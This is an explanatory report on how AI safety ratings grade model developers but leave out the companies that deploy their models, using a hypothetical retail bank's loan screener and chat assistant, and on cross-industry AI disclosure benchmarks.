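# How companies that deploy AI are rated on safety and governance, and how responsibility is divided between them and the model developers

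## Who builds, supplies and uses an AI model

An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as answering questions or summarising documents, and other companies can build it into their products. The organisation that trains a model is its developer; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or in the services it offers customers. Banks, hospitals, energy companies and most other large firms are deployers. Many of them use third-party models, which they did not train and usually access over the internet, and which the owner can change.

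The best-known AI safety ratings grade only developers. Deployers are instead subject to regulators, statutes, contracts and courts. Whether these are enough to hold deployers accountable depends on which company controls which part of a working AI system.

A retail bank, for example, might use an AI chat assistant to answer customers' questions and an AI screening tool to read and score loan applications. It buys both from a vendor, a software company that builds products on a developer's general-purpose model and sells them to deployers such as the bank. The model runs on a cloud host's computers. Of the 352 finance companies covered in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 74% had at least a pilot of AI customer support and 54% had at least a pilot of AI credit-risk modelling, though much of the latter is probably older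 statistical software.

### Who decides what

The developer makes the earliest decisions, which apply to every customer. It selects the training data and trains the model on them, producing a very large set of numbers called weights, which most developers keep private. It then does safety training, rewarding the answers it wants and penalising those it doesn't, so that the model declines, for example, to help someone forge a payslip. The developer also writes a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with the model. Such a policy might require a person to review any decision about credit. The developer also decides when to release new versions and retire old ones, so a bank that tested its loan screener in March may be running it on a different model by September.

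The cloud host decides where the data is stored, who can access the machines and what happens when the service fails. It often also sells access to the model. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. These included OpenAI's distribution of its models through Google Cloud, and the Chinese internet company ByteDance's access to OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud. A bank that buys access through a cloud host may have no contract with the model's developer.

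Out of the general model the vendor makes a product. It writes the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, for instance to discuss only this bank's accounts and never to quote an interest rate from memory. It connects the model to data and tools, such as the bank's price list or a program that looks up a balance. In the screening tool, the vendor also decides how the model's reading of an application becomes a score between 0 and 100. (A bank with enough engineers can do all this itself, and then the vendor's decisions are the bank's.)

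The bank is responsible for the rest. It chose to use software on loan applications. It sets the thresholds, refusing applications that score below 40, approving those above 70 and sending the rest to a loan officer. It decides how many minutes the officer gets per file, and whether the officer sees the applicant's documents or only the score. It also handles complaints. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), counts the ability to challenge, appeal or override a decision as part of human oversight, and only the bank can offer any of these to a refused applicant.

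| Decision | Who mainly decides | What the bank can do if it is unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Ask for documentation, or choose another model |
| Safety training | Developer | Test the model's behaviour and put filters around it |
| Usage policy | Developer, sometimes with terms added by the cloud host | Negotiate or go elsewhere |
| Model updates | Developer; the vendor may choose when to switch | Ask for notice, retest, stay on an old version while it lasts |
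| Hosting and storage | Cloud host | Choose a region, restrict access |
| Instructions to the model | Vendor, often with settings for the bank | Adjust the settings, ask for changes |
| Connected data and tools | Vendor builds the connections, bank grants access | Withdraw access |
| Threshold for a decision | Bank | Change it the same day |
| Human review | Bank | Add staff, time or information |
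| Complaints | Bank | Reopen the case, compensate the customer |

Industry bodies divide the roles more finely. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix*, a catalogue of security measures, separates the company that builds an application from the one that runs the platform connecting applications to models. The *Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) adds data suppliers and whoever operates the model day to day. The division of responsibility also depends on the kind of service. In its guidance on AI security, Microsoft leaves most of the work to a customer that runs its own model on rented machines, and much less to one that buys a finished assistant such as Copilot. A customer that buys an assistant still has to manage how its people use it and secure the data they put into it.

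### The same model in two jobs

Suppose the model misreads a figure in one document out of a hundred. If the bank's staff use it to summarise notes from 10,000 of their own meetings a year, about 100 summaries will contain a wrong number, but someone who was at the meeting will notice, or nobody will need the number. If the bank uses the same model to score 10,000 loan applications, about 100 applicants will get a score based on a wrong figure. Some will benefit from the error, while others will score below 40 and be refused without any employee opening the file.

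The model has the same weights and error rate in both jobs. Its errors caused an injury rather than a nuisance because of the task the bank chose and its decision to let low scores through without anyone reading them. No test of the model alone could detect that difference, which is the basic problem with leaving deployers out of the ratings.

Other faults come from the model itself. Stanford HAI describes a test of whether models can tell knowledge from belief. The models handled a false belief well when the question attributed it to someone else. When the user held the false belief, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and that of R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, fell from above 90% to 14.4%. Customers often express such beliefs to a bank's chat assistant. For example, a customer might write that she believes her fee-free period runs until June, when it ended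 in March. A good reply has to address both what she thinks and what is true, and an assistant that confuses the two will do worst with the customers who most need help.

The bank can work around this weakness by making the assistant look up the terms before it answers, or by passing such conversations to an employee. It can't fix the underlying problem, because that lies in the model's weights, which the developer holds. However, some developers publish their weights or sell further training as a service, which lets a skilled deployer attempt part of the repair. Both models named here are old, and newer ones may well do better, but that improvement would come from their developers.

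A third possibility is that no single part is at fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that risk may arise from the way the parts interact, and so stay invisible until someone uses the whole system. Suppose the developer updates the model, and it now assesses self-employed applicants slightly more cautiously. The vendor's unchanged formula then gives them scores five points lower. The bank, which hasn't changed its threshold, refuses people it would have sent to a loan officer a week earlier, yet each of the three companies could defend what it did.

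### Companies with more than one role

Developer, vendor and deployer are roles a company has in relation to a particular system, and large companies have several of them. Microsoft trains models, rents out computing power through Azure, sells Copilot, and builds OpenAI's models into its own products. Amazon trains models and runs the cloud business Amazon Web Services, and in 2023 it agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, whose models compete with its own. Cen and colleagues note that OpenAI is a research laboratory, a supplier of models and the operator of a chatbot.

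Many banks also both develop and deploy AI. They train models on their own records to detect fraud or estimate credit risk, and for those models they have no outside developer to ask for a fix. A rating of Microsoft or a bank therefore needs to state which role it covers, because Microsoft's care in training a model doesn't show how carefully it would use one to screen job applications.

### How much firms rely on outside models

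The best recent figures come from British finance, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, surveyed 196 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the firms used AI. Third parties supplied 39% of the firms' AI systems and 53% of those the firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The regulators caution that changes in respondents and scope limit comparisons between years, but within this survey, third-party AI was more common among highly material systems than among AI systems overall.

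These figures may understate the dependence, since a system a bank builds itself can still run on another company's model. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked about this more directly, and 63% of the finance companies it surveyed had internal workflows that ran on external models. OpenAI supplied 76% of the companies, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%, and a company could use several. The answers came from volunteers between October 2025 and January 2026, and smaller institutions were over-represented, so the order may have changed since and the largest banks may differ.

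Supply is also concentrated at the cloud level. In the British survey, the three largest suppliers held 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships. Cen and colleagues looked at publicly reported ties between companies that concern AI models, and found that the best-connected tenth of 1,204 companies held about 85% of them. The count is biased towards the 36 large developers from which the search started. It also doesn't weight ties by revenue, which Cen and colleagues suspect would show still more concentration. Because many banks rely on the same suppliers, a fault in one popular model can affect them all at once. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has warned that where thousands of firms share suppliers, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system" (quoted in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

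### Four ways to hold a company to account

A public rating is a grade or score that outsiders publish, often based on what the company itself discloses. Anyone can read it, and a bad one damages the company's reputation and may drive away some customers. Supervisors can examine a company in much more depth. Bank examiners, for example, can demand documents and question staff, but they normally keep their findings confidential, so the bank's customers learn nothing from them.

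A legal duty sets out in advance what a company must do, such as test a system or keep a person in charge of it, and a regulator may punish a company that neglects the duty even if nobody was harmed. The EU AI Act assigns such duties by role, using its own legal definitions. Liability applies after damage has occurred. For example, an applicant refused by a bank can go to court, where they must link a loss to something the bank or its suppliers did, and they receive compensation if the case succeeds.

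A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. The bank in the example might satisfy its examiners, comply with every statute and still lose a lawsuit. It might also have no public grade, which means only that nobody has published an assessment, so the applicant would learn less from it than from a failing grade.

### The accountability gap

An accountability gap is a mismatch between who is answerable for a harm, who could have prevented it, who holds the evidence and who is publicly assessed. The customer who was mistaken about her fees complains to the bank, but the developer was the one that could have trained the weakness out of the model. The developer also holds the training and testing records, the vendor may hold the conversation log, and if any company in the chain has a public safety grade, it is the developer. In the case of the misread loan application, the bank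 is answerable and could also have prevented the harm by having someone open the file, but no outside rater looks at how the bank set its thresholds.

Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that in the British survey, 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Regulated firms are still responsible for their own checks on suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* attributes the lack of knowledge mostly to commercial confidentiality, and adds that a supplier may not know it has created a risk.

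Regulators, finance companies and vendors disagree about who should be responsible. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked them, regulators most often (38%) placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution. Only 18% of finance companies and 16% of vendors did the same, and both groups preferred to decide case by case. A decent argument for the regulators' answer is that the applicant deals only with the bank, and a bank that could blame its supplier would have less reason to choose suppliers carefully.

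Several recent legal proposals would instead place more responsibility on whoever had control. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), owning the finished system does not by itself make a company responsible for layers it cannot control. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would divide liability by how far each party's intent shaped the harmful output, so a deployer that removes a model's safeguards would bear more of it and the developer less. This approach works well for removed safeguards but seems less helpful for the self-employed applicants, whom no one in the chain intended to treat differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would weigh contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm, without releasing the deployer from responsibility.

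Singapore has issued guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The guidance advises organisations to clarify how risks and obligations are divided between themselves and outside parties such as model developers, the law firm CMS reports in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

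## Why ratings of AI developers leave out the companies that use their models

Three of the most detailed ratings of AI developers measure different things. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades developers' safety practices from A to F. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, scores the promises in developers' written safety policies. A group of university researchers scores how much developers disclose. None of the three grades companies like the retail bank in the example, and adding such companies to the lists would not be enough to fix that.

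### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the Future of Life Institute looked for companies that have released the most capable models available, or that once did and still invest in building new ones. It judged capability by the 11 April 2026 rankings from Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral from France, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it continues to invest heavily in research.

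The institute then examines each company on 37 indicators. An indicator is a single practice or fact, such as whether the company has made its whistleblowing policy public. The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities.
- Current Harms (9): results on safety tests, privacy, safety incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): the company's written policy for managing severe risks.
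- Existential Safety (4): preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4): legal structure and whistleblowing.
- Information Sharing (10): disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

For each indicator, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from what the companies had published, but also from benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that companies rarely disclose. Five of the nine companies answered it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai). The institute cannot check what companies say about themselves, so it assumes that official reports are true.

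Seven outside experts in AI research and governance graded every company in the domains closest to their own fields. They gave letter grades against an absolute standard and decided how much each indicator within a domain should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 0 for an F), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains into an overall score. Because the domains count equally, the four governance indicators together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

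Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C, Meta (1.32) a D+, and Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) a D-. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but the tables give a C, which matches 2.28 on the institute's scale. The companies did worst on Existential Safety, where none got more than a D+ and six of the nine got an F.

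Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A panel less worried about these risks might well have given higher marks, but it would still have graded the same nine companies, because the institute chose them before the reviewers saw any evidence.

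### Applying the 37 indicators to a bank

If the institute dropped its selection rule and tried to grade the bank, which buys in its chat assistant and loan screener, some indicators would work as written and others would work after some rewording. The rest would not measure how a company that trains no model handles its AI. The table shows how many indicators fall into each group, by domain. This classification is the author's, not the institute's, and several placements are debatable.

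| Domain | Apply as written | Could be adapted | No meaning for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Current Harms | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **All 37** | **10** | **12** | **15** |

Half of the Risk Assessment domain concerns abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The institute looks at whether the developer tests for them, how hard it tries to draw them out of the model, and whether it runs controlled trials of how much more harm people could do with the model's help. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe what one of its models could contribute to a weapon. If the bank repeated that exercise, it would learn only about its supplier's model. The other half of the domain is easy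 to apply to the bank. The bank could hire outsiders to feed invented loan applications to the screener before launch, and have another firm review those tests. It could also offer a bug bounty, a reward for reporting faults, to anyone who gets the chat assistant to reveal another customer's balance.

Under Current Harms, the indicators on user privacy and the handling of major safety incidents apply to a bank without change. If the screener wrongly refuses 300 people, the incident indicator would cover whether the bank finds them and reopens their files. Watermarking, or marking AI output so that others can detect it, could become a duty to label machine-written letters and chats. The institute added the indicator on military use to see how companies govern AI in high-stakes settings. For a bank, the nearest equivalent is a policy on which decisions about customers it will leave to software.

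Protection against fine-tuning has no such equivalent. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can remove the model's safety training, and it is up to the model's owner to build safeguards against that. Four more indicators in this domain are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and the bank would be reporting its developer's scores. The placement of these four is the most debatable in the table, because the bank could run the same questions on its finished assistant, with the vendor's instructions and filters in place. Counting them as adaptable would change the totals to 10, 16 and 11.

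Risk governance, one of the four Safety Frameworks indicators, fits any company because it concerns who is responsible for a risk and who checks that person's work. The other three, on identifying, analysing and treating risks, would need a different list of risks, with wrongful refusals and leaked account details in place of weapons and loss of control. Under Existential Safety, planning how to survive superhuman AI and running a technical safety research programme are jobs for developers. But the bank could monitor what AI agents do inside its own systems and support outside research by giving academics access to anonymised loan decisions.

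All four Governance and Accountability indicators apply to companies that deploy AI without changes. They cover whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, whether its whistleblowing policy is public, how good that policy is, and what has happened to employees who spoke up. A loan officer who notices that the screener misreads foreign payslips needs the same whistleblower protection as an engineer at OpenAI.

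Only some of the Information Sharing indicators suit a bank. The bank could publish its assistant's standing instructions, if the vendor agreed. It could report serious incidents to the authorities, and it probably lobbies on AI rules already. If some indicators were reworded, it could also publish an account of how its systems are supposed to behave and answer a version of the institute's survey, which could keep the 16 questions on whistleblowing. Three other indicators record participation in voluntary schemes written for developers: the G7's Hiroshima reporting process, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. For the last two indicators, the bank's chief executive could sign a statement against superintelligence and give speeches about catastrophic risk, but neither would show how the bank handles loan applications.

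So 22 of the 37 indicators could produce information about the bank, which is a lot for an index designed around the most advanced developers. But most of it would be about the company in general. No indicator covers where the bank sets its refusal threshold, how long a loan officer gets per file, or whether a refused applicant can appeal. The bank could do well on all 22 and still refuse people because of misread figures.

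### What SaferAI and the Foundation Model Transparency Index measure

SaferAI concentrates on safety frameworks, the policies that describe how developers will identify and control catastrophic risks. Developers promised at the Seoul summit to publish these frameworks, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies that had done so. They used 65 criteria, each scored from 0 to 100%, in four equally weighted groups. Vague language lowers the score, so a company that "may consider" pausing development scores lower than one that commits to it. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%.

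These scores rate what companies promise, which can differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing test results but then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. They also disclose that SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. This rating and the AI Safety Index are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the index's Safety Frameworks domain, although the institute's own reviewers do the grading.

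The criteria come partly from older high-risk industries, including finance. The median developer scored 0% on having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. Large banks normally have both, so the example bank might score higher than most developers on governance if SaferAI rated it. But the bank has no reason to publish a framework for controlling frontier models that it doesn't build, so SaferAI can't rate it. Stelling and colleagues do mention deployers, but as readers who can use the scores to understand what operational and liability risks they might inherit.

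The third rating, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures openness by checking whether 13 developers of foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) disclosed each of 100 pieces of information. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, perhaps partly because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the researchers had made several old ones stricter.

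Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. The last group comes closest to covering deployers of anything in the three ratings. Wan and colleagues looked for the five enterprises that use the model most, the largest government contracts, and the split between consumer and business use. They also checked whether the developer offers extra safeguards for enterprise customers, gives guidance on responsible use, and explains how and how often it enforces its usage policy.

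A bank that screens loan applications with a developer's model could use these disclosures. A clear usage policy shows whether the developer allows automated credit decisions. Two of the indicators on the model cover whether the developer publishes a log of changes and a procedure for retiring old versions. The bank could use these documents to find out that the model was no longer the one it tested in March.

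The developer still receives every point. If OpenAI named its five largest corporate customers and the bank was one of them, OpenAI would gain a point and the bank would not be scored. Developers also disclosed very little in this area. Wan and colleagues list the use and impact of models after release among the topics on which companies were most opaque.

Participation is also falling. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers compiled reports for six companies that hadn't agreed, and ten more received no score. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Another said that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to enterprises, but the index's top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21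 Labs, all sell mainly to enterprises.

### Why the bank has no grade

A selection of results shows how often even developers go without a grade in one rating or another.

| Company | AI Safety Index (2026) | SaferAI | Transparency Index (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | F | 16% | 14 out of 100 |
| DeepSeek | F | No score: no published framework | 32 |
| Alibaba | D- | No score: no published framework | 26 |
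| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | No score: no published framework | No score: did not respond |
| Microsoft | No grade: not selected | 18% | No score: declined |
| Cohere | No grade: not selected | 8% | No score: declined |
| IBM | No grade: not selected | No score | 95 |
| The example bank | No grade | No score | No score |

The bank is left out for several independent reasons, the simplest of which is the selection rule. The bank has released no model, so it has no leaderboard rank and the Future of Life Institute never considers it. The institute plans to add companies and regions as the field changes, but under the same rule any companies it added would also be developers.

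If the institute selected the bank anyway, someone would have to remove or replace the 15 inapplicable indicators before a grade made sense.

They would also lack evidence on the other 22. A developer usually releases a new model with a document about its testing, but banks have no similar custom when they start using AI to screen loan applications. Some datasets do score companies in every industry on what they publish about AI, but companies earn points just for publishing. The institute doesn't grade a bank that publishes no test results, because it hasn't selected the bank, but missing evidence can count against the companies it does select. DeepSeek's documentation for its V4 model didn't mention tests for biological or cyber risks, and DeepSeek got an F for Risk Assessment.

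The raters' aims explain these choices. The Future of Life Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks. SaferAI, in a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, wants more accountability from the private companies "shaping the development of AI". Organizations with these aims will naturally rate the companies that build the most powerful models and write indicators about weapons and loss of control.

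The Future of Life Institute considers immediate harms as well as catastrophic risks. The executive summary of the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), describes the index as assessing both, and Current Harms makes up a sixth of the overall score. In the 2026 edition, the institute admits that this domain understates real harm and lists what it misses, including AI-associated psychosis, effects on education and environmental costs, but the list doesn't include wrongful loan refusals. The institute's aim is probably the main reason the bank has no grade, since the selection rule and most of the unsuitable indicators follow from that aim.

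### Why no grade is neither a pass nor a fail

A bank has no grade in the index because nobody has assessed it, so a customer who sees an F next to xAI can't take the bank's missing grade as a good sign. One bank might have a loan officer read every low-scoring application, while another refuses them all unread, and neither would appear in the index.

A cautious purchasing department might mistakenly treat every company without a grade in the AI Safety Index as worse than one graded C+. Neither IBM nor Cohere has a grade in the index, but IBM has the best transparency score on record, and Cohere has the lowest score that SaferAI gave. Those two ratings measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but a rule that treats the two companies alike because both are missing from the index would be hard to defend.

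Applying the index to the bank unchanged would produce a failing grade with almost no information about its lending. If the bank earned an A in Governance and Accountability and an F in each of the other five domains, partly for not testing whether its supplier's model could help build weapons, its average would be 4.0 divided by six, or 0.67. The lowest passing grade, a D-, starts at 0.7, so the bank would fail alongside xAI.

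A failing grade based on a proper assessment is much more useful than no grade, because it comes with evidence that outsiders can check and recommendations that the company can follow or dispute. For instance, xAI's reviewers found no data on whether its model could automate AI research, and xAI can respond by publishing some.

The distinction is less clear in practice because some failing grades reflect missing information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a company does little or discloses little. Its reviewers disagreed about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found almost nothing to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation. Even in such cases, an F means that experts looked for evidence and didn't find enough.

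### Should raters grade only developers?

Raters have sensible reasons to concentrate on developers. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and grading even those takes a lot of work. Wan and colleagues needed a year to cover 13 companies, and Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words to explain the scores of 12. There are many thousands of deployers, and a hospital and a bank use AI for such different purposes that a common set of indicators would be hard to write.

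A correction by the developer also reaches everyone who uses the model. Most of the finance companies in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI as a supplier, so one improvement to an OpenAI model could benefit many of them without their doing anything. Companies that use a model can hardly fix some of its faults themselves, such as a tendency to mishandle a customer's false beliefs. The argument for focusing on developers is even stronger for the extreme risks that most worry the institute. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a bank can't prevent that by using the model carefully, because the person who wants the weapon will use the model somewhere else.

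These reasons support grading developers first, but a developer's grade doesn't cover the companies that use its models. The bank that reviews its refusals and the bank that doesn't might both use Anthropic's model, and both could advertise that they rely on the top-ranked company in the index. No change to the model's weights would require the second bank to review its refusals. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in production.

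A developer may not know what its customers do with its model. According to the Future of Life Institute, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the system had been used, and that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". That criticism is fair to the extent that Anthropic chose to supply a military customer and set the terms. But the military, as the deployer, decided what to do with the model's output, and the index doesn't grade the military.

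Mistral, which came last with an F, objected to the index on similar grounds. It told Axios that the institute's approach penalises developers who publish their weights, because the enterprises that use such models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral has an interest in making this argument, which doesn't explain why it has published no safety framework. But it is right that the enterprises make those decisions, and none of the three ratings checks whether they add the controls.

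## Scoring companies in all industries from what they publish about AI

Some organisations assess companies that only use AI as well as those that train models. Their comparisons, called disclosure benchmarks, cover large companies from many industries, so a bank or an electricity supplier can appear in the same dataset as Microsoft. The organisations read what each company publishes and record whether it has, for example, an AI strategy or a policy on human oversight. What a bank publishes about AI may have little to do with how it handles loan applications.

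### From a document to a yes or no

The organisation behind a benchmark chooses which companies to score, usually by size, and sets a list of mostly yes-or-no questions. Its researchers or software then search each company's public documents for the answers. Companies can correct the record, for instance by pointing to a policy that the researchers missed. The organisation then publishes a score for each company, or totals for the whole group if it prefers not to name them.

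Small rules about evidence can decide how a company is scored. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that compares large companies' effects on society, asks technology companies whether they publish their own AI principles. Under the research guidance on Wikirate, a website that hosts the answers, a company must have written the principles itself, and they must cover its whole group. A web page or a privacy policy counts as evidence, but an annual report doesn't. If the example bank were in this benchmark and printed its principles only in its annual report, it would get a no. It could get a yes by copying them to its website, without changing how it screens loans.

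### The AI Company Data Initiative

The largest project of this kind is the AI Company Data Initiative. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the information company's charitable arm, launched it in 2024 and developed its questions with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), the two published the first results, which cover 2,972 companies in 11 sectors and more than 100,000 data points, or roughly 34 per company.

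To choose the companies, the foundation estimated how much AI threatens workers and human rights in each industry, and included more companies from the riskier ones. Within each industry, it favoured companies with a high market value and many employees. It aimed for about 60% of the companies to come from developed markets, and investors could also nominate companies. The final list includes 192 companies in finance, 261 in health care, 278 in energy and 328 in utilities.

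The questions cover governance, the workforce, and data and security. They include whether the company has an AI strategy, follows a recognised code or standard, lets users of its AI systems report ethical problems, and carries out impact assessments, which are studies of whom a system might harm and how.

A language model searched annual reports, privacy policies, web pages on AI and similar documents for the answers. It was instructed to fill in an answer only where a document stated it explicitly, and to put anything that needed interpretation in a separate field. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample. The foundation also invited companies to correct and add to their entries, and it thanks 14 for sharing their practices. For nearly all the others, the answers presumably rest on the model's reading of public documents. The foundation dropped a few companies because it found too little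 information about them, which will have raised the figures very slightly.

| What the company reports | Share of the 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by a board or committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| A way for users to have their data deleted and kept out of AI systems | 16% |
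| Adherence to a named governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A human rights impact assessment | 7% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |
| A channel for employees' complaints about AI | 2.3% |

(A launch notice from the UN Innovation Network rounds the share with a governance framework down to one in ten.)

Companies report plans and committees far more often than the controls needed to carry out those plans. Of the 836 companies that reported an impact assessment, only 28.7% also reported a policy on human oversight. An assessment might reveal that a bank's loan screener misreads foreign payslips, but the finding helps nobody unless a particular person has the authority to switch the screener off.

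Finance does better than most sectors. In finance, 24.1% of companies named a governance framework, compared with 2.9% in energy (about eight of 278 companies), although a quarter of the energy companies had an AI strategy. Financial companies also made up 31% of those with a register of AI models, the largest share of any sector, but that is only about 25 companies. The foundation and UNESCO give no separate results for utilities, one of the largest groups in the dataset, so the energy figures may not hold for the companies that run power grids.

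Two of the questions concern AI from outside suppliers. Among companies with an AI strategy, 24% had a policy for evaluating the data used to train their AI systems, including systems they bought. About one in five had a policy on sharing data with AI suppliers. The share was about 12% or lower among financial and health-care companies and about 17% in information technology. At the example bank, a data-sharing policy might settle whether the vendor can keep applicants' payslips and train other products on them. It wouldn't show whether the bank had tested the loan screener before using it. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO suggest that companies at the end of the supply chain may lack the power or skill to find problems in a supplier's data. That fits the British survey, in which few firms claimed deep knowledge of the AI they had bought.

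A customer can't look up a particular bank in the published results, because the foundation and UNESCO publish totals by sector, region and company size, but no scores for named companies. Companies that take part receive a scorecard, and investors who support the project get data for comparing companies. The published results include case studies of named companies, including Vodafone and the Brazilian bank Banco Bradesco, but with a warning that inclusion is not a rating. The example bank could therefore be one of the 192 financial companies and still have no public grade, unless it is large enough to appear in the separate index from the company Evident, which ranks banks on their use of AI.

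### Technology companies under pressure from investors

The World Benchmarking Alliance covers fewer companies but names them. It studies 2,000 companies but examined AI practices at only 200 technology firms, according to Sustainable Investor's *Global Benchmark Highlights AI’s Human Rights Blind Spot*. The alliance published the results in January 2026 in *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*. Of the 200 companies, 77 had public AI principles, 41 had included respect for human rights in them, and 38 had committed to a regional or international framework. Only 24 explained how they govern AI internally, and none showed that it had carried out a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of the AI it develops, buys or uses. Nearly 60% of the companies met none of these five requirements, according to the alliance's later brief, *Closing the workforce blind spot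 in corporate AI governance* (2026).

The alliance also brings together a coalition of investors who question companies directly. By November 2025, it had 64 members, which together managed $11.3 trillion. They had approached 76 companies since 2022, and 52 (68%) had responded, the alliance reports in *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). However, a bare acknowledgement counted as a response, and only 31 companies agreed to a meeting. The largest companies were the hardest to reach, and of the five biggest technology companies, only Microsoft actively took part.

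About 20 of the companies that investors tried to reach were outside the core technology industries, in areas such as retail, entertainment, property and transport. They are the companies in the group most like the example bank, because they mainly sell something other than technology. Most of them published less about AI than the technology companies did and were less willing to talk. Netflix, Spotify and the Canadian company Rogers didn't respond to the investors. Among the ride-hailing companies, only Uber kept up a dialogue, and it still had no public AI principles in January 2026. Some companies argued that the risks mattered less in their business and that standards were still immature. The list includes no banks or hospitals, and both are regulated much more heavily than streaming services, so it offers only suggestive evidence about them.

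In the first phase, investors approached 44 companies, and 19 of them published their first AI principles within a year and a half. ChatGPT appeared in the same period, and many companies would probably have written something about AI anyway. The alliance calls the link between the investors' pressure and the new principles a correlation, but adds that some companies privately credited the investors with starting or speeding up their decision. Progress has since slowed, with nine companies publishing principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 the year before.

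### What US companies tell their shareholders

Companies listed in the United States also have to describe the main risks to their business in an annual filing, Form 10-K. The Conference Board, a business research group, counts how many of the large US companies in the S&P 500 index name AI among those risks. The share rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026).

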